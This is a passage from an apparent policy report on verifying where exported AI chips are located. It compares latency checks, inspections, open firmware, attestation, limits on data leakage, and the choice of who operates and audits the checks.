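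CSET takes a less favourable view of mail-in inspections. Feldgoise explains to Tavenner that CSET judged five kinds of location verification by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only latency checks and physical inspections met all four criteria, and mail-in inspections fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge one such problem, that an owner could send a different chip or a replica with the right serial number. Embassy staff would not have to rely on the label if they could power up the chip and have it sign a random number.

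CSET also compared the costs of the two methods that met its criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than latency checks. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but its consistency suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on any single one. The ranking also makes sense because adding another data centre to a latency check costs very little once the servers are running, while every inspection requires someone to travel to the site.

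### The replica servers

Inspectors can be fooled, even though people still tend to trust physical inspection most because an inspector can see and touch the equipment. In the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro, including its co-founder Liaw, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. They allegedly gave the replicas the manufacturer's labels and stickers with the right serial numbers. One of the accused also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

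The case has not been tried, but if the allegations are true, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have recorded every missing server as present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check labels for tampering, and confirm that the equipment works. For stronger proof, they suggest having a powered-on chip cryptographically attest to its identity.

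The inspector could choose 20 servers at random, have the operator switch them on, and send each chip a random number to sign. A dummy server can't pass this test because it has no secret key. The test uses the same identity key as a latency check, but the inspector is standing next to the machine, so there is no need to estimate its distance. Buyers would have to let the inspector connect a device to their servers or use a device that both sides trust.

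Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site, and BIS's export records don't show this. Data-centre operators with Validated End User status must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Without a similar record for other buyers, an inspector may notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds, but not that a few hundred are missing.

Even honest, careful inspections can fail if inspectors visit only the places a company has declared. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, regularly checked Iraq's declared facilities but failed to detect its secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald say this was partly because the agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. The IAEA later began to use a wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors have the same problem,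 because diverted chips are somewhere the owner hasn't declared.

### Data centres with no outside connection

Some military, government and banking systems are air-gapped, meaning that they are physically separate from outside networks. If a latency check were the only option, the operators would have to connect these systems to an outside network or buy chips elsewhere.

On-site inspection best suits sites that restrict outside connections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act allows periodic audits partly to protect such sites. A video link would add another outside connection, and returning chips may be impossible where security rules prevent hardware from leaving the building. An inspector can work under the operator's supervision, using equipment that the operator has examined and keeps afterwards.

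These visits would need to be random or at short notice to be useful, as Rehman argues for inspections in general. A defence ministry won't let a foreign official arrive unannounced, but it might accept a vetted local inspector with a day's warning. If air-gapped sites are exempt from latency checks, a smuggler's front company could avoid the checks by claiming to be air-gapped. BIS should therefore require buyers to declare air-gapped sites before the chips ship, and inspect those sites before approving further orders.

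### Where to send the inspectors

For a connected data centre in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, a simple latency check can provide most of the evidence BIS needs that working chips are not in China. The check can be run every month on every chip without anyone entering the building. In Hanoi, it would need more landmark servers nearby or a second method to supplement it. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests secure satellite positioning for sites near a border, though the owner would have to install an antenna. Otherwise, BIS would have to inspect these sites more often.

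Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking latency first and following up anomalies with video or a visit. To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose 50 of 1,000 data centres divert chips. After repeated attempts, the latency check leaves 19 of the 950 honest sites (2%) unresolved and flags 40 of the 50 diverters. Thorough inspections of those 59 sites would find the 40 diverters, whereas inspecting 59 sites chosen at random would find about three.

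The check would still help if smugglers were much better at avoiding it. If it flagged only 10 of the 50 diverters, inspectors would find those 10 in 29 visits, while 29 random visits would find one or two. Even a fairly unreliable latency check can therefore help BIS use its few inspectors well, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

The ten diverters that passed in the first version are harder to find because they would be among 941 sites with clean results. Visiting 47 of those sites at random, or one in 20, would have only about a 40% chance of reaching at least one of them. Inspectors would do better to follow tips, shipping records, or a lasting change in how long a site's chips take to reply. IAPS notes that such a change may mean someone has moved the chips, although a new internet connection can have the same effect. An operator that tells the verifier about planned network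 changes would avoid some of these visits.

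## What open firmware can and cannot show a buyer

The reply in a latency check comes from firmware that a buyer normally can't read. If the maker published that code, a data centre operator in Kuala Lumpur could search it for a shutdown command or a routine that copies customer data, instead of relying on the maker's assurances. But "open" can mean several things, and Nvidia has so far not published the code for the parts that a worried buyer would most want to see.

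### What Nvidia and AMD publish today

The most open piece is the Fleet Intelligence agent, a program that customers install on their servers to collect data about the chips and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says it released the agent's source code "for auditability", and that the agent only reads data and doesn't change the server's settings. Nvidia (2026) provides the code with instructions for compiling it, under an Apache 2.0 licence that lets anyone copy or alter it.

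Nvidia's *Architecture* shows readings passing from the chip through the driver, a software library and a monitoring program to the agent. Nvidia lists the monitoring program, Data Center GPU Manager, among its open-source tools, but its *RPM Installation* requires a package named "datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary". A buyer can therefore see what the agent does with the readings, but not everything that happens to them before they reach it.

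The driver is also partly open. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia transitioning to open-source GPU kernel modules for Linux* reports that in May 2022 Nvidia released the source code for its data-centre chips' kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. It later made the open version the default. Customers can compile these modules themselves, but Nvidia tells them to take the rest of the driver from its own package of the same version. According to Spiria's *Nvidia frees its Linux drivers* (2022), Nvidia kept two important parts closed: CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use its chips, and the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the chip.

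The GSP firmware is the bigger gap for a buyer who fears hidden functions. Nvidia says the firmware takes over tasks that the driver used to do on the server, so some work moved into closed code as the driver became readable. An owner can look up the firmware's version number, such as 550.78, but the number does not show what the code does. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes 62 MB of GSP files for three generations of graphics cards, all in binary form, which is very hard to analyse. Nvidia does not appear to have published the source since.

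AMD's position is similar. Its Linux driver is open but loads closed firmware. Phoronix put AMD's firmware files at 80 MB, covering about a decade of chips, including its Instinct data-centre accelerators. AMD has been more open with its server processors, and in 2023 it published the source code of the firmware that protects customers' virtual machines on them. This is a useful precedent for publishing security firmware, although it does not involve an AI chip.

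### What each level of openness adds

| What the maker provides | What a buyer can confirm | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source for the program on the server | Which data the program collects and sends | The firmware underneath may do something else |
| Source for the chip firmware that signs replies | What the signing code can read and change | The released file may not match the source |
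| Reproducible builds | The released file comes from the published source | One buyer may receive a different file from everyone else |
| Public log of released versions | The file is one that everyone can inspect | The chip may run a file that is not in the log |
| Attestation of the running version | The chip reports a version from the log | The hardware that makes the report may be faulty or dishonest |
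| Open hardware root of trust | How that hardware should work | The factory may have built something different |

Compiling the same source twice often gives two different files, because the compiler adds details such as the time and the folder name. A reproducible build uses set versions of the tools and removes those details, so anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. A buyer in Malaysia and a university in Germany could each compile Nvidia's source and check whether the result matches Nvidia's release bit for bit.

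Attackers have exploited this gap between source code and released software. In 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into the build process of SolarWinds, an American software company, which then signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. In 2024, someone hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool. Part of it was in the release files but not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins on his computer were taking half a second longer than they should.

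Nvidia's *Releases* provides checksums (short digital fingerprints) for each version of the Fleet Intelligence agent. Customers can use these to confirm that a download is the file Nvidia posted, but not that Nvidia built the file from the published source.

A public log addresses the threat of firmware altered for a single customer. Suppose the US government ordered Nvidia to send special firmware to one Malaysian neocloud. Every other customer would still have the normal version, and nobody would notice. If Nvidia had to enter each release in a public log that it could add to but not edit, the neocloud could refuse any firmware that wasn't in the log. Apple uses this approach for its Private Cloud Compute AI servers. iPhones send data only to servers whose software is in a public log.

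Attestation connects the log to the chip. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own service checks the chip's signed firmware measurements against Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. From a pass, the buyer learns that the chip is running firmware that Nvidia built, but not what that firmware does. With published source and a reproducible build, the buyer could work out the correct measurement without Nvidia's help. Nvidia supports this attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

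### Open roots of trust

Attestation relies on a hardware root of trust, a small circuit that starts before the rest of the chip, protects its secret key, and measures the firmware before it runs. If this circuit reports false measurements, buyers cannot trust any later attestation report.

Two projects publish complete designs for such circuits. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that designers can build into a larger chip. OpenTitan, which Google started with the British non-profit lowRISC, began as a separate security chip that sits beside the main processor. A block inside the AI chip is much better for location checks, because a smuggler could remove a separate security chip, leave it in Singapore to respond to the checks, and send the AI chip to Shenzhen.

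An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. A laboratory can cut open a few samples and examine them under a microscope, but it can't do that to the chips a buyer wants to use. No one can add Caliptra to chips already in data centres.

### Reading the code without being able to change it

Verification would lose much of its value if smugglers could install their own firmware, so the maker must publish the code without letting owners install altered versions. It can do this by publishing everything except its signing key. The buyer compiles the source, removes the signature from the official release, and checks that the two files match. If the buyer changes the code, the chip rejects the new file because it lacks a valid signature.

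The source code does not contain the chip's secret key, so publishing the code does not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of that key as the main security problem for remote location checks. Publishing the code could still help someone find a bug that exposes the key.

The agent on the server needs different treatment because the server's owner can alter it freely. Fleet Intelligence judges location from the server's data as well as from response times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A smuggler could rewrite the agent to send false server data, but could not use it to forge the chip's signature or make a distant chip answer faster. BIS should therefore rely on signed replies and their timing, and treat everything else from the agent as weak evidence.

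### What stays out of sight

In December 2025 Nvidia wrote that its chips have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Buyers can't verify the part about hardware by reading the firmware source. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a hidden circuit triggered by one particular input would not appear in the code.

Source code also describes only one version of the firmware. A later signed update could add functions that buyers never agreed to, such as remote disablement. If the maker publishes the source code for each update before buyers install it, they can compare it with the current version and refuse the update. This helps much less if they would lose their warranty or their next licence by refusing.

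The signing key is the hardest problem. Anyone who steals it, or can force the maker to use it, can produce firmware that every chip accepts. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, which criminals used to make malware look legitimate. Those certificates could not sign chip firmware, but the theft shows that even Nvidia can lose control of signing material. A log and attestation could reveal a chip running unlisted firmware, but perhaps only after the firmware had done harm.

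### Limiting what can leave the building

A buyer can limit leaks without reading any code. Suppose each check sends one fixed 500-byte reply an hour, and the customer's own firewall blocks all other traffic from the checking system. The contents of the replies can then carry at most

24 × 500 bytes = 12,000 bytes, or 12 kB, a day

even if the firmware is malicious. An AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. One chip would need more than 200,000 years to leak it this way. If all 4,000 chips in the earlier example shared the job, they could send 48 MB a day and would still need 57 years.

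A single reply could still leak small secrets, since it has room for 15 typical encryption keys of 32 bytes each. The buyer should therefore also limit what the reply can contain. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same message, and malicious firmware could hide data in its choice among them. Some older RSA formats allow only one, so a firewall that knows the message and the chip's public key could discard any reply that isn't exactly right. The firewall would have to see the reply unencrypted, but this is acceptable because neither the random number nor the signature needs to be secret.

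The chip could also send information by answering slightly early or late. If the landmark server could tell 1,000 different delays apart, each reply would carry about 10 bits, or 30 bytes a day. The firewall can stop this by releasing every reply exactly 10 milliseconds after the challenge came in. That would work with a nearby landmark server in Singapore, where a reply within 20 milliseconds rules out China, but not in Hanoi, where the limit is just over 1 millisecond.

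The 12 kB figure is based on one reply per check. Landmark servers typically repeat the measurement 20 times, which would raise the limit to 240 kB a day. Checking once a month would lower it to 10 kB a month, so a buyer has good reason to ask for fewer checks.

None of this limits what a landmark server sends in, and a hidden function in the chip might respond to one particular "random" number from the server. The firewall could mix the server's number with one of its own before passing it to the chip, then send the firewall's number back with the chip's reply. The server could still check the signature, but nobody outside could choose exactly what the chip receives.

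Fleet Intelligence normally sends far more than this. By default, it exports health data every minute and runs attestation once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*. Customers can switch off types of data, send the traffic through their own proxy server, or write the output to local files to see what it contains. Nvidia's November announcement did not specify which of these settings foreign neoclouds may change. A mode that sent only identity and location would remove most of the traffic, and Nvidia could probably offer it with little extra work.

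### Whether publication helps attackers

Published code helps smugglers and hackers find flaws. The danger is greatest for firmware, because data centres are slow to install updates and nobody can change the start-up code built permanently into a chip. A public fix can temporarily increase the risk, because it reveals the flaw to attackers before many customers have installed the update.

Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will review it carefully, and serious flaws can remain in it for years. In January 2024 Quarkslab, a French security company, disclosed nine such flaws in the network code of EDK II, the open-source project behind the start-up firmware of many PCs and servers. But Quarkslab could examine the code without asking permission, and manufacturers could fix their products once it reported the flaws.

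Keeping code secret doesn't reliably stop attackers from seeing it. In 2022 the security company Eclypsium reported serious flaws in MegaRAC, AMI's closed firmware for managing servers remotely. Eclypsium began its research after AMI's code leaked online, where criminals could have read it too. Before the leak, secrecy had also prevented the data centres that relied on MegaRAC from checking its code for flaws.

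A maker can get many of the benefits of open firmware before it publishes anything. With AMD's cooperation, Google's security researchers reviewed the firmware that protects virtual machines on AMD's server processors. AMD fixed the flaws they found before Google published its report in 2022, and released the source a year later. The security firm NCC Group reviewed a pre-release version of Caliptra for Microsoft in 2023, when the designers could still change the circuit.

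Nvidia's own arguments also make secrecy hard to defend. In August 2025 it wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A location check that the buyer knows about is not a backdoor, but a buyer who can't read the code has to trust Nvidia that it doesn't contain one. For a small new program, private review followed by publication is worth the risk. The case for publishing a chip's entire firmware is weaker, because it is much larger and may contain many old flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

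### What could be ready within a year

The best tradeoff is to publish only the signing program's source code, with a reproducible build. If the program had 5,000 lines and a reviewer could check 150 lines an hour, one reading would take about 33 hours. Reviewing all of Nvidia's GSP firmware would take far longer, and publishing it could expose trade secrets. A review that found no problems would give the buyer little assurance unless the signing program ran separately from the chip's compute controls. Even then, the review would show only that the location check adds little risk, and the buyer would still have to trust the closed firmware it already relies on.

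A public log would cost little more, and the buyer can set up the firewall limit without waiting for anyone. Attestation already works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but Nvidia would have to extend the attestation tool to Hopper before buyers could use it to confirm which firmware version their H100s run.

These steps could fit the one-year timetable in Huizenga's amendment, which gives Commerce 270 days to publish draft regulations. IAPS estimates that a rollout would take six months, which would leave some time for outside review. Making the build reproducible is much easier for a new program than for an old one.

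An open root of trust such as Caliptra needs a redesigned chip, so it would not be ready in time for the amendment, which calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Caliptra is better suited to the stronger mechanisms that Commerce may consider later.

The amendment does not require anyone to publish source code. Commerce could still propose that requirement in its draft regulations for any firmware that responds to location checks. If Nvidia needed more time, Commerce could accept a closed-source program at first, provided that buyers could cap its traffic at their own firewalls and Nvidia committed to a date for publishing the code.

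## Who tests the mechanism and who runs it

Few buyers can review firmware themselves, so published code helps most of them only if they trust whoever reads it. They also have to trust whoever runs the landmark servers and keeps the results. Testers need deep access to the maker's code but no data about buyers, so a foreign buyer might accept an American laboratory as the tester. Operators need almost no access to the code, but they do need some data about buyers for as long as the chips are in use. The same buyer might therefore refuse to let an American company keep a record of where its chips are.

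### What a laboratory examines

A location check has to satisfy both the buyer and BIS. The buyer wants evidence that the signing program can't change the chip's speed, power or memory, that its replies contain nothing extra, and that the chip keeps working if the checks stop. BIS wants evidence that nobody can copy the chip's key or produce its signature on another machine. One laboratory could test all of this, but a chip maker that mainly wants export approval might pay only for the tests that matter to BIS.

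Nvidia has already had its H100 chip tested by an outside party. Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the chip passed validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for equipment that handles secret keys. It passed at Level 2 of four, which requires that tampering leave visible evidence. The certificate is useful to BIS, but a buyer can't learn from it what else the chip's firmware can do.

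Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products, could cover more of the buyer's questions. The maker first writes a "security target", which identifies the exact version under test and lists the maker's claims about it. A licensed laboratory studies the design, repeats some of the maker's tests and tries to defeat the claimed protections. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

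More than 30 countries, including the United States, Malaysia and Singapore, recognise each other's certificates. The National Security Agency runs the American scheme, so its approval would do little to reassure a buyer who fears American surveillance. A Malaysian laboratory could test the chip instead, and the American scheme would recognise the result.

The standard has serious gaps for this purpose. Countries normally recognise certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless the test follows a jointly written set of requirements, and laboratories don't have to see any source code below the fourth level. Laboratories also test only the claims the maker lists in a document called the "security target". If that document covers the signing of replies but not remote disablement, a chip with a kill switch could pass. BIS and buyers' governments could prevent this by jointly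 writing a "protection profile", a standard list of requirements for one type of product, that requires source-code review and the absence of any shutdown function.

A certificate also applies to only one version, and firmware changes often. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.), which handles updates better. A maker gives its source code to a security firm from an approved list. The firm publishes a short signed report with a digital fingerprint of the firmware and a list of unfixed flaws, while the maker keeps the details private. A buyer can compare that fingerprint with the one its own chips report through attestation to confirm that they run the reviewed version.

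S.A.F.E. lets the maker choose and pay its reviewer, so a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the maker. Common Criteria laboratories have the same incentive, although a national body checks their work. BIS would have less reason to please Nvidia, but it has little or no capacity to test firmware, and foreign buyers would doubt its word on the question they care about most. It would be better if the maker paid and the buyers' governments chose the laboratory. Britain went further with Huawei, and its experience shows what such testing can achieve.

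### Britain's Huawei centre

British telecoms companies began installing Huawei's equipment in the mid-2000s, and the government worried that China might use it to spy on or disrupt their networks. In 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff held high-level British security clearances and worked with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The staff could read Huawei's source code and take its equipment apart.

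In 2013 the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the centre checking Huawei's products was staffed by Huawei's employees. A government review kept this arrangement, partly because it gave the staff better access to the company's code and engineers. The review also led to an oversight board in 2014, chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with members from the government, the telecoms companies and Huawei. Outside auditors checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

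The centre found a great deal of bad engineering. According to the board's 2019 report, it counted 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software for one 4G base station. Some were old enough to have well-known flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But an attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

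The centre also struggled to show that the code it read matched the code in the network. Huawei's build process produced different files from the same source code, and some of its tools were out of date. In 2018 the board reported that it couldn't be confident that the centre had examined exactly the source code Huawei used to build the software running in Britain. A reproducible build would have prevented this problem, which remained after eight years of privileged access.

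In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei stay in the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks, with its share capped at 35%. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that they could no longer manage the risk. In July the government banned companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment they already had.

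Testing didn't settle whether Huawei could be trusted, because much of the worry was about the future. The centre could examine existing software, but it couldn't predict what Huawei would ship next or what China's government might one day order the company to do. A laboratory that reviews Nvidia's firmware will likewise be unable to predict what Washington might order Nvidia to do.

The centre is still partly useful as a model. Britain kept buying from Huawei for about ten years after it opened, although low prices also helped. A chip laboratory would also have less to check, because it could concentrate on one small signing program, while the centre dealt with whole telecoms networks. Before agreeing to a similar centre, a buyer's government should insist on a reproducible build and the right to publish what the testers find. Nvidia may resist publication, because the board's reports damaged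 Huawei's reputation.

### Fleet Intelligence: the maker as operator

Nvidia already runs the largest known system for checking where AI chips are. It announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring chips' health, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The rule on partner status, which Tom's Hardware reported on 6 November, at first applied only to cloud companies in Southeast Asia. The announcement of 30 November extended it to all neoclouds outside the United States.

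According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia did not specify a start date, which chips are covered or a penalty for refusing. It also didn't say how many of its chips are in use, so we can't calculate what share the 100,000 it monitors represent.

The open-source agent on each server sends Nvidia readings of each chip's power, temperature, memory and how hard the chip is working. It also monitors the server's processor, disks, network traffic and containers, the packages that hold customers' software. Nvidia's *Usage* shows that the agent can read the operating system version, the network interfaces and the machine's unique identity number.

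The location estimate combines attestation data with response times, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The Decoder compares its accuracy with that of other internet-based location services. Nvidia has published much less about the location estimate than about the health monitoring. The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.6 in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list new charts, alerts and reports but no location estimate, and they mention network latency only as a measure of how quickly data reaches the service.

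The notes do describe a feature that could provide evidence for an audit. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report that Nvidia signs digitally. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that any third party can confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced the report and that nobody has altered it. If a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur gave BIS one of these reports, BIS could confirm that the neocloud hadn't edited the list.

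But a genuine report can contain false information. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", each representing a physical or cloud location. Since version 1.4.2, the zone's name has come from the agent, and Nvidia tells customers to supply it when they enrol a server. An owner could therefore label a server in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur 1", and the report signed by Nvidia would contain that false label.

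Nvidia also had to fix a bug that showed duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 chips, according to the notes for version 1.3. Such a bug is minor in a health monitor, but in an audit it could make an honest company look as if it had copied a label. The service also accepts chips for which Nvidia doesn't support attestation, such as the H100 and, since version 1.4, the older A100. For these, BIS would have to rely on what the agent reads from a server that the owner controls.

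The owner can also stop reporting with a single command, which deletes the agent's credentials so that it can't send anything further. This is reassuring for a customer who wants to leave. Nvidia would presumably notice, because the service records when each machine last reported. The consequences depend on penalties that Nvidia hasn't announced.

### Who sees the records

The customer sees its own data on a dashboard, and Nvidia receives all of it. A cloud provider that rents servers to another company can set up alerts about that tenant's machines and see Nvidia's analysis of some faults. BIS gets records through audits. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will get anything else.

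Nvidia says the service will also continuously collect anonymous fault data from all customers so it can build models that predict failures. This probably benefits customers, but checking a chip's location doesn't require this data. Utilisation data is more sensitive because it would show Nvidia how busy a neocloud's chips were just before the two companies negotiated the next order.

Nvidia has a conflict of interest in judging its own customers. If it reports that a large buyer has diverted chips, it loses the buyer and may create evidence against itself under the "knowledge" test. Pressure from Congress gives Nvidia a strong reason to look strict for now, but that reason may weaken once Congress loses interest.

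The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sees company control as a strength because companies would notify the government only after "confirming a diversion". Buyers would probably like that, but it lets the company decide when a suspicion is confirmed, and a company that doesn't want to confirm a diversion could prolong its investigation.

### CSET's case for an outside operator

CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. Its main reason is to avoid conflicts of interest, since an outside operator wouldn't lose a chip sale by reporting a failed check. The same operator could also cover both Nvidia's and AMD's chips.

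CSET also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a third party. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud sells 500 chips to a company in Bangkok. If each owner had to report its own chips, the seller might assume the buyer was now responsible, while the buyer might not know it had to report anything. A single responsible organisation would still expect the chips to be in Malaysia and would ask about them when they failed the check.

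The reporter needs a list of owners and authorised locations, which is the most sensitive record in the system, so it would be safer for someone else to run the servers. The designer could be the reporter, since it already knows many of its customers, and the outside operator could run the checks. To prevent the designer from withholding bad results, the operator could automatically notify BIS of any chip still unresolved after 30 days.

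CSET suggests that regulators first let each responsible company use the method it prefers, and that BIS decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. This would help buyers, who could compare operators before any of them became compulsory. But Nvidia's system already has a head start, and a neocloud that has installed it may not want to install another.

An outside operator would still need the chip maker's help to confirm that a chip is genuine. Intel sells a service that verifies whether customers' computers are running trusted software, and the service can also cover Nvidia's chips. According to Intel, when a customer asks for a check of both the computer and the Nvidia chip, the service forwards the chip's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service and passes on Nvidia's signed answer. A location operator that worked this way could time the replies independently, but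 Nvidia would still decide whether each chip was genuine. The operator would be more independent if Nvidia gave it the certificates and reference values it needs to check the evidence itself.

Certification by BIS may also lead a foreign buyer to see the operator as a branch of the US government. The geolocation company GeoComply, which could become an operator itself, proposes servers "controlled by trusted entities and hosted in friendly jurisdictions". A buyer in Jakarta would want to know who trusts these entities and which countries consider the jurisdictions friendly.

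The case of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, shows that ownership and location both matter. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain large amounts of SWIFT's data. SWIFT could not easily refuse because it kept a copy of its records in the United States. When newspapers revealed this in 2006, it caused an outcry in Europe. SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe could stay in Europe, and in 2010 the European Union and the United States agreed on rules for further requests that let European overseers block searches.

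SWIFT kept its customers after the scandal, but they had few alternatives. A chip operator should from the start keep records in the buyer's region under an agreement that limits American requests for them, as SWIFT did after the scandal. An American operator would be a poor choice even with servers abroad, because US law can compel an American company to hand over data it controls in other countries.

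### Giving the buyer's government a part

A buyer's own government could help run the checks. Argentina and Brazil have done something similar since 1991 through a joint agency that inspects their nuclear facilities. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects them and reaches its own conclusions, so neither country has to rely entirely on the other's word.

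Malaysia and the certified operator could each run a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur to time responses from the same chips. The operator would send BIS a result only if the two measurements agreed. A disagreement would lead to a joint inspection. Malaysia would see all the data that left the country, and BIS would have a second measurement in case someone tampered with the first. Malaysia has its own reason to take part, because it has required a permit for exports and transshipments of American AI chips since July 2025.

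A host government may want to protect a local company or the investment it brings, so an official could warn a neocloud about an inspection or explain away a failed check. The independent server limits this risk for checks but not for inspections. Some buyers also distrust their own government more than they distrust Nvidia, so private companies should be able to choose an operator without government involvement.

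| Operator | Conflict of interest | Data exposure | Acceptability to a foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | May lose a customer, or incriminate itself, by reporting | Learns how customers use its chips | Familiar, but subject to American orders |
| BIS | None over sales, but has reason to want extra data | The US government holds every record | Lowest |
| Certified third party | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Depends on where it keeps its records | Fairly good if it isn't American |
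| Joint body | Host government may protect local firms | Records can stay in the country | Best for buyers who trust their government |

A certified third party from outside the United States looks like the best choice for most commercial data centres. State-owned buyers would probably prefer the joint body, and the extra server would cost little.

### Accredited auditors

Servers can't resolve every failed check, so someone has to visit the sites that remain in doubt. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could do this. They prefer methods that rely on private companies because BIS is short of staff. No accreditation system exists yet, but a separate IAPS report by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes one.

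Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS give auditors secure access to the relevant export filings, which the government keeps confidential for commercial and security reasons. These filings could reveal a company's suppliers and expansion plans to an auditor who also works for its competitors. BIS should therefore release only the records for the site in question, and bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they inspect.

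How testers are paid matters even more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to surprise repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

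Chip auditors could work in the same way, since they would face much the same temptation to please whoever pays them. Their work would be harder than the Gujarat auditors' because chips, unlike smokestacks, can be moved to another country. Exporters would pay into a fund in proportion to the chips they shipped, and BIS or a joint body would assign an auditor at random from an approved list. A second auditor would repeat a few inspections. If the list included firms from the buyer's country, the buyer could rule out some nationalities in advance without choosing the individual auditor.

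### The least data an operator needs

To run a latency check, an operator needs to know which key a chip uses to sign, which firmware the chip should run and how quickly the reply must arrive. It doesn't need to know who owns the chip, so the reporter could give each chip a random code and keep the list that connects codes to owners. The operator couldn't leak or hand over that list because it would never have it.

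| Information | Landmark operator | Central reporter | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code and public key | Holds | Holds | Sees only if unresolved |
| Pass or unresolved, with the date | Holds | Holds | Sees totals and unresolved cases |
| Firmware fingerprint | Checks | Not needed | Not needed |
| Exact reply time | Keeps the latest only | Not needed | Sees only in an investigation |
| Owner and authorised country | Not needed | Holds | Sees only if unresolved |
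| Street address | Not needed | Not needed | Asks for before an inspection |
| Power, temperature and utilisation | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

BIS already has some of this information from licence applications, so the table shows only what the checks would add. The operator keeps the latest reply time only to spot sudden changes, and can delete it after comparing it with the next one.

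The chip's internet address could still reveal its owner. A buyer can hide the address by sending replies through a relay run by another company, but this adds some delay, so it wouldn't suit a site near a border. At other sites that use a relay, the operator would know only that a chip with a certain code had answered in time.

Monthly checks at a data centre with 4,000 chips would produce 48,000 results a year. If the same chips sat in 500 servers, and each server's agent sent health readings every minute, as Fleet Intelligence's does by default, Nvidia would receive about 263 million sets of readings a year. Neoclouds that find the health monitoring useful could keep it under a separate agreement that they were free to end.

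The operator should keep each pass or unresolved result for five years, as long as US rules already require exporters to keep their records. The buyer should receive a signed copy of every result at the same time as the reporter. If BIS later accused the buyer of diversion, the buyer would have its own evidence and wouldn't have to ask Nvidia or the operator for help.

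## Which chips, countries and data a rule should cover

A rule that covers too many products or countries will burden buyers who could never have helped a smuggler, even if its checks collect little data. If it covers too few, smugglers can see which ones it leaves out and use those instead.

### The products in the Act

The Chip Security Act uses US export classification numbers to define which products it covers. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment lists 3A090, the class for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, the class for computers that contain them. It also lists several classes ending in ".z", which are for products that meet the same performance limits but that BIS classifies elsewhere for another reason, such as their encryption. The May 2025 bill, which AGORA reproduces, had a similar list but far fewer exclusions.

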